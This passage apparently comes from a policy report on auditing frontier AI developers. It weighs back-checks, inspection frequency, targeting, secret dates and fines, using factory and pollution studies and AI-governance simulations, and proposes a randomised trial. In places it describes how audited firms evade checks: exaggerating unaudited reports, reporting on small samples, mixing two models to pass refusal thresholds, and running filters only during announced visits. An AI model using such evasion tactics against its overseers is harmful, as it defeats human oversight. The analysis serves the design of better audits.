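Back-checks are the most promising part to copy, because they need far fewer people than full audits. On the earlier assumptions, a public body would need 50 to 60 full-time testers to cover every major release, but only 10 to 12 to repeat a random fifth of the tests. AISI or CAISI could do this with their present staff. Like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, neither competes with private auditors for work. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model the first auditor tested, because otherwise a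 different result might only reflect an update.

It is harder to decide what counts as a correct audit. Two teams in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. A second team auditing an AI model can rerun an evaluation or reread a log, but it may score the same runs very differently, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Back-checks would therefore be good at catching invented or careless results, but much worse at catching loose judgement about whether safeguards are adequate.

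Paying for accuracy could even do harm. If an auditor's pay fell whenever its findings differed from a second team's back-check, an auditor that discovered a new way around a model's safeguards would lose money when the second team missed it. A regulator could avoid this by penalising auditors only for problems that they missed and the second team found. It could also pay a bonus for any new flaw that the second team could reproduce.

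## How inspection frequency, discretion and penalties change what firms do

An audit, even an honest and accurate one, will make a developer test more thoroughly only if a bad report would cost it more than the testing. The effect also depends on how often auditors come, what they choose to examine, and whether the company knows in advance. Economists have measured some of these effects in studies of factories, workplaces and city air quality. For AI companies, the closest work consists of theoretical models and simulations.

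### When complying pays

A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule if

cost of complying < chance of detection × (penalty + other losses)

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. The other losses include lawsuits, lost customers and delayed releases.

Suppose Osier's framework lists 20 controls, such as running evaluations on schedule and keeping a filter switched on. An auditor checks 8 of them at random and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control checked. The chance of catching a given fault is then 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%. If the fault stays in place and the auditor again picks 8 of the 20 at random each year, the chance of catching it within three audits is 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%.

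Now suppose the fault is that Osier skipped $50 million of testing. Over one audit cycle, skipping it loses money on average only if getting caught would cost Osier more than $50 million ÷ 0.32, or about $156 million. If Osier saves the money once and auditors can still discover the gap in later years, three audits lower this figure to about $73 million. But if Osier saves another $50 million every year until it is caught, the figure stays at $156 million, because each year adds a new saving as well as a new risk. Repeated audits therefore deter a one-time shortcut better than a recurring one.

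The maximum fines in California and New York, $1 million to $3 million per violation, are far below this level. California would have to count more than 150 violations to reach $156 million. An annual audit like Illinois's raises the chance of detection, but a $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh a $50 million saving even if detection were certain.

The EU's maximum fine, €600 million for Osier in the earlier example, is large enough in principle, because a 32% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €192 million. But a company will discount the maximum if it expects the Commission to be lenient. At the same 32% chance, a fine a tenth as large would have an expected cost of only €19 million.

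In the United States, then, nearly all the deterrence has to come from losses other than fines. Those losses might be enough, since $156 million is only about 0.0125% of OpenAI's valuation, and a published finding that a company had skipped its own safety tests could easily cost it more. But Anthropic withstood whatever it lost by dropping its promise to pause. If publicity is the main deterrent, a developer's right to redact the audit report matters more than the size of the fine.

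Somebody also has to notice the violation and act on it. New York City found one violation of its law on hiring tools where state auditors found at least 17 possible ones. A company that expected about a 6% chance of being caught, as those figures suggest, would skip the $50 million of testing unless getting caught would cost it at least $850 million.

The same auditor can deter Osier much more or much less, depending on how it chooses the controls:

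| Controls the auditor examines | Chance of catching the fault | Losses needed to deter a $50 million saving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 at random | 32% | $156 million |
| 16 at random | 64% | $78 million |
| 8 that include the faulty one, thanks to a good tip | 80% | $63 million |
| 8 that Osier knows in advance, with the fault elsewhere | 0% | No penalty is enough |

In this example, targeting checks well helps more than doubling their number does, and advance knowledge of the checks makes them useless. Field studies of other industries support both points, though the effects are smaller.

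### More inspections or better-aimed ones

The pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, let economists change how it inspected factories. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

Duflo and colleagues think poor targeting explains the weak effect, because inspectors found fewer extreme violators on random visits than on visits the regulator chose. Extreme violators were also the plants that faced serious penalties. In the working-paper version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the other group. Twice as many visits at half the cost each would leave a plant's expected loss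 roughly unchanged, so it had little new reason to clean up.

To separate the effect of frequency from that of targeting, the researchers then modeled how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. They estimated that half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though the experiment didn't measure this directly. The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

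Discretion also has drawbacks. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, points out that a regulator with discretion may inspect some plants less often than the law prescribes, which lets them pollute without fear. In AI, officials could also use discretion to single out a company they dislike.

Random inspections can still work well. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly picked for a safety inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces it had not picked. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

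Random selection makes this result credible. If inspectors visit a factory after an unusually bad year, injuries there will probably fall the next year anyway, so the visit will look effective even if it achieved nothing. If they mostly visit dangerous factories, a simple comparison with safer ones can make inspections look harmful. According to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which discusses these inspections, matching and regression methods can produce highly inaccurate estimates when inspectors choose where to go.

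The two studies are compatible. The Californian one measured the effect of a random inspection compared with no inspection. In Gujarat, the extra visits were added to inspections by officials who already had some idea where to look. A first check may therefore achieve a lot even if the auditor picks the developer at random, while later checks need better targeting.

Neither study shows how much of the effect came from fear of penalties. An employer may repair a machine because it fears a fine, or because the inspector pointed out a danger it hadn't noticed. For AI, pointing out unnoticed dangers could be just as valuable as the threat of a penalty, because a company can't fix a fault it doesn't know about, such as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, however large the penalty.

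An auditor can combine targeted checks with random ones, which preserve some chance of catching a fault when the auditor's suspicions are wrong or the company can predict them. Suppose Osier's auditor uses five of its eight checks for the controls it suspects most and draws the other three at random from the remaining 15. If those five include the faulty control half the time, the chance of catching the fault rises from 32% to 48%. If the auditor's suspicions are no better than guesses, the chance stays at 32%. If Osier can predict all five targeted controls and keeps the fault elsewhere, the three random checks still give the auditor a 16% chance.

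### Announcing the dates

Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations measure air pollution only once every six days, on a public schedule. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite estimates to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that the air was worse when the stations were off. The average gap was less than 2%, but it was larger when a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the temporary improvements.

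This is good evidence about predictability in particular, because the weather and the working week don't follow a six-day cycle and so can't easily explain the pattern. The small average gap also shows a limit to this kind of gaming, since a city can't switch off most of its pollution for a day.

An AI developer might find it easier to behave differently on the day of an audit. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a safety or fairness measure every six months for six years. An auditor checks 4 of the 12 reports. The company exaggerates its results by five percentage points whenever it expects not to be caught.

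In the simulation, when the company knew which reports the auditor would check, it told the truth in those and exaggerated in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. When the company didn't know which reports would be checked, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs. A company that always exaggerated lasted 1.3 reports on average before the check that exposed it, and one that tried to guess which reports would be checked lasted 2.1.

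Secret dates don't stop a different trick, which is to base a report on less evidence. The simulated auditor allows for chance, so it flags a result only if the gap between the reported and true values exceeds

1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

where *m* is the reported value and *n* is the number of cases behind it. For a value of 50%, the allowance is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and nearly 10 with 100. The company can therefore hide its five-point exaggeration by reporting on 100 cases, even if the auditor checks every report. A rule requiring at least 500 cases exposed this trick at the first audit. It would also flag an honest company that simply had fewer cases.

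The simulated company follows fixed instructions and doesn't weigh profits against fines, and the auditor always knows the true value. Burnat and Davidson also chose some of the numbers to make the tricks work. The simulation can help find gaps in an audit plan, but it can't show how often real companies exploit them.

Whether an AI auditor should keep its visits secret depends on what it is checking. Osier's testing logs from March will look the same in June whether or not the auditor announced its visit, provided nobody can alter them. But Osier could run a filter or a monitoring team properly for the week of an announced visit and neglect it afterwards. Surprise visits are therefore most valuable for checking safeguards that have to work every day.

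Firms can also exploit published pass marks. Suppose a law requires a service to refuse more than 70% of dangerous requests in biology and more than 70% in hacking. One version of Osier's model refuses every biology request and half of the hacking ones, and a second version does the reverse. Neither version complies alone, but if Osier sends each request to one of the two at random, the service refuses 75% in both subjects and passes. An attacker can repeat a request until the version that is weaker in that subject answers.

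Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that this weakness is general in their mathematical model. A regulator that sees only a service's outputs can exclude every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if no mixture of non-compliant models produces a compliant result. A list of separate pass marks often fails this condition. The regulator could exclude such mixtures with a stricter standard, but would then reject some compliant providers.

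### Announcing the amount

A regulator might gain by publishing how much it will inspect, even if it keeps the dates secret. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *Governing AI Forgetting*, using a game about machine unlearning, the removal of the influence of someone's data from a trained model. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so its operator prefers to do less of it. The auditor decides how many tests to run, and a single failed test brings a fine and an order to complete the unlearning.

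In the main version of the game, the chance of detection is

1 − exp(−*mε*)

where *m* is the number of tests and *ε* measures how much influence the operator may leave behind. If *ε* is 0.1, ten tests catch the operator 63% of the time, twenty catch it 86% of the time, and thirty catch it 95% of the time. Each extra batch of tests adds less. Larger fines also have a diminishing effect, because every further improvement in unlearning costs the operator more accuracy than the last.

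More surprisingly, the auditor may do best by testing less when the violation is worse. Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of a test. By the paper's formulas, the auditor should run about seven tests against an operator with an *ε* of 0.1, and will catch it half the time. Against an operator with an *ε* of 0.5, it should run about five tests and will catch it 90% of the time.

But this auditor chooses the number of tests that maximizes its income from fines minus the cost of testing. If the fine is too small to cover that cost, it doesn't test at all. A safety regulator that kept the fines it collected would have the same incentive, which is a good reason to fund it some other way.

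Lin and colleagues then let the auditor announce the number of tests before the operator acts. This always leaves the auditor better off by its own measure of success, because the operator now responds to the announcement, but it may not help users. An auditor that cares enough about fine income will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the operator will unlearn less. An auditor that cares mainly about deletion has reason to announce more tests.

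This is consistent with the evidence from air monitoring. A regulator can make the threat of inspection credible by announcing how much it will inspect, but if it also announces the dates, companies know when they can safely cheat. It could promise every developer four checks a year and keep the dates secret.

The unlearning game differs greatly from frontier testing. It assumes that tests are independent and that the auditor uses the best possible test. The researchers checked their formula for lost accuracy using a small model with 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits.

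### Who the rule applies to

A rule for one company can also change how much effort other companies put into safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. The developer first chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, and each one's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

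The table applies their formulas to two companies with equal costs and an equal share of the revenue. The units are arbitrary.

| Minimum safety standard | Safety from the developer | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

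When a standard of 0.49 applies only to the specialist, the developer knows that the specialist must meet it whatever happens. The developer therefore does nothing, which saves its costs and leaves the specialist with almost no profit. The product is slightly less safe than it would be with no rule.

When both companies face a suitable standard, safety doubles and both earn more. Without the standard, each holds back because it would pay the full cost of extra safety but receive only half of the extra revenue. With it, each company knows that the other will also do more.

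The backfiring happens only when the specialist's standard is weak, meaning no higher than the safety the two companies would have reached anyway. The paper's lead author says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law. The model also assumes that companies always comply, so it has no inspectors and no chance of escaping detection. It assumes that customers pay more for safety, which is less likely when the danger is to strangers.

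This result counts against leaving safety to the hospitals and software companies that use the models, but not against most laws on frontier testing, which put their main duties on the developer. A similar problem could arise with outside testing, though Laufer and colleagues did not study it. Osier may cut back its own red-teaming if it expects a government institute to red-team every model, and wait for the institute's results. A law could reduce this risk by requiring Osier to finish its own tests first and hand over the results.

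### From factories to frontier AI

Pollution and workplace injuries are common across thousands of sites, and inspectors know how to measure them. The AI harms that worry regulators most are rare. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of causing a very serious incident in any year. Over ten years, the expected number of incidents is 2.5. If audits reduced the risk by 9%, as inspections did for injuries in California, they would prevent about 0.2 of an incident, which is too small an effect to distinguish from chance.

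A 9% fall in injuries is a good result for a safety inspection, but reducing the risk of a catastrophe by the same proportion would leave 91% of it in place. Audits with effects of that size could therefore be only a small part of what is needed to reduce that risk.

Evidence about how companies respond to detection should carry over to AI better than evidence about the harm they cause. A developer deciding whether to skip a test faces much the same calculation as a factory deciding whether to run its pollution controls, even if the skipped test has only a tiny chance of ending in disaster. The result on predictability also seems likely to carry over, because it depends on how easily a company can improve its behaviour for a short time, and a developer can turn on a filter faster than a city can clean its air.

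The evidence on targeting needs more adjustment to apply to AI. Gujarat's regulator had to choose which of many plants to visit. An AI regulator can visit every frontier developer, but it has to choose which models, controls and risks to examine at each one. Past harm is also a less useful guide for these choices, because a factory that polluted last year will probably pollute this year, while an AI company with no incidents may have been lucky. The regulator would have to rely on incident reports, staff complaints and odd test results.

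### A trial for AI audits

Comparing developers that invite outside evaluators with those that don't is a poor way to judge audits, because the companies chose for themselves. Comparing workplaces that inspectors picked with those they passed over has the same flaw.

There are too few frontier developers to assign whole companies at random, but a regulator could assign individual tests. On the earlier assumptions, five developers make about 17 major releases a year. If auditors examine each for three threats, that gives about 51 tests. Every release would get a basic audit, since no regulator would want to leave a dangerous model unchecked for the sake of an experiment. The regulator would then draw lots for the rest:

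- whether auditors repeat one of the developer's evaluations or five
- whether the auditor chooses which controls to examine or draws them at random
- whether the developer gets two weeks' notice or none.

Developers would have to know the number of repeat evaluations before starting their own testing, or the extra checks couldn't deter anything. The regulator would keep the other two draws secret until the visit, except for the notice itself. Penalties are harder to vary, because a company could fairly object to paying more than a rival for the same violation. A legislature could instead raise the fines for different duties in a random order.

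Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a large trial of a US federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. An AI regulator could follow this precedent by picking out the models it is most worried about and assigning extra checks at random among them.

Because serious harm is so rare, the trial would have to measure earlier signs of it:

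- how many hours the developer spent on testing, and with what methods
- how far its reported scores differed from those of the repeat evaluations
- how many serious flaws a separate team found in a fixed number of hours, without knowing which audit the model had received
- how long the developer took to fix them, and how much the audit delayed the release.

If the developer consents, the regulator could also plant known faults in copies of the developer's logs and test systems. This would show how often auditors notice a fault in a control they examine. The example at the start of this section assumed they notice it 80% of the time.

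The main difficulty is running enough tests. Suppose the separate team finds a serious flaw in 30% of cases after an ordinary audit, and more frequent checks would halve this to 15%. The trial would need about 120 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 51 cases a year, that would take almost five years, or longer if results for the same model tend to agree, and the models and tests would have changed by then.

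The planted faults would give answers sooner, because 17 audits a year, each covering 20 controls, provide 340 places to hide a fault. A regulator could also start with the companies that build products on frontier models, since there are many more of them. It would then have to judge whether a small software company responds to an inspector in the same way as a developer worth a trillion dollars.
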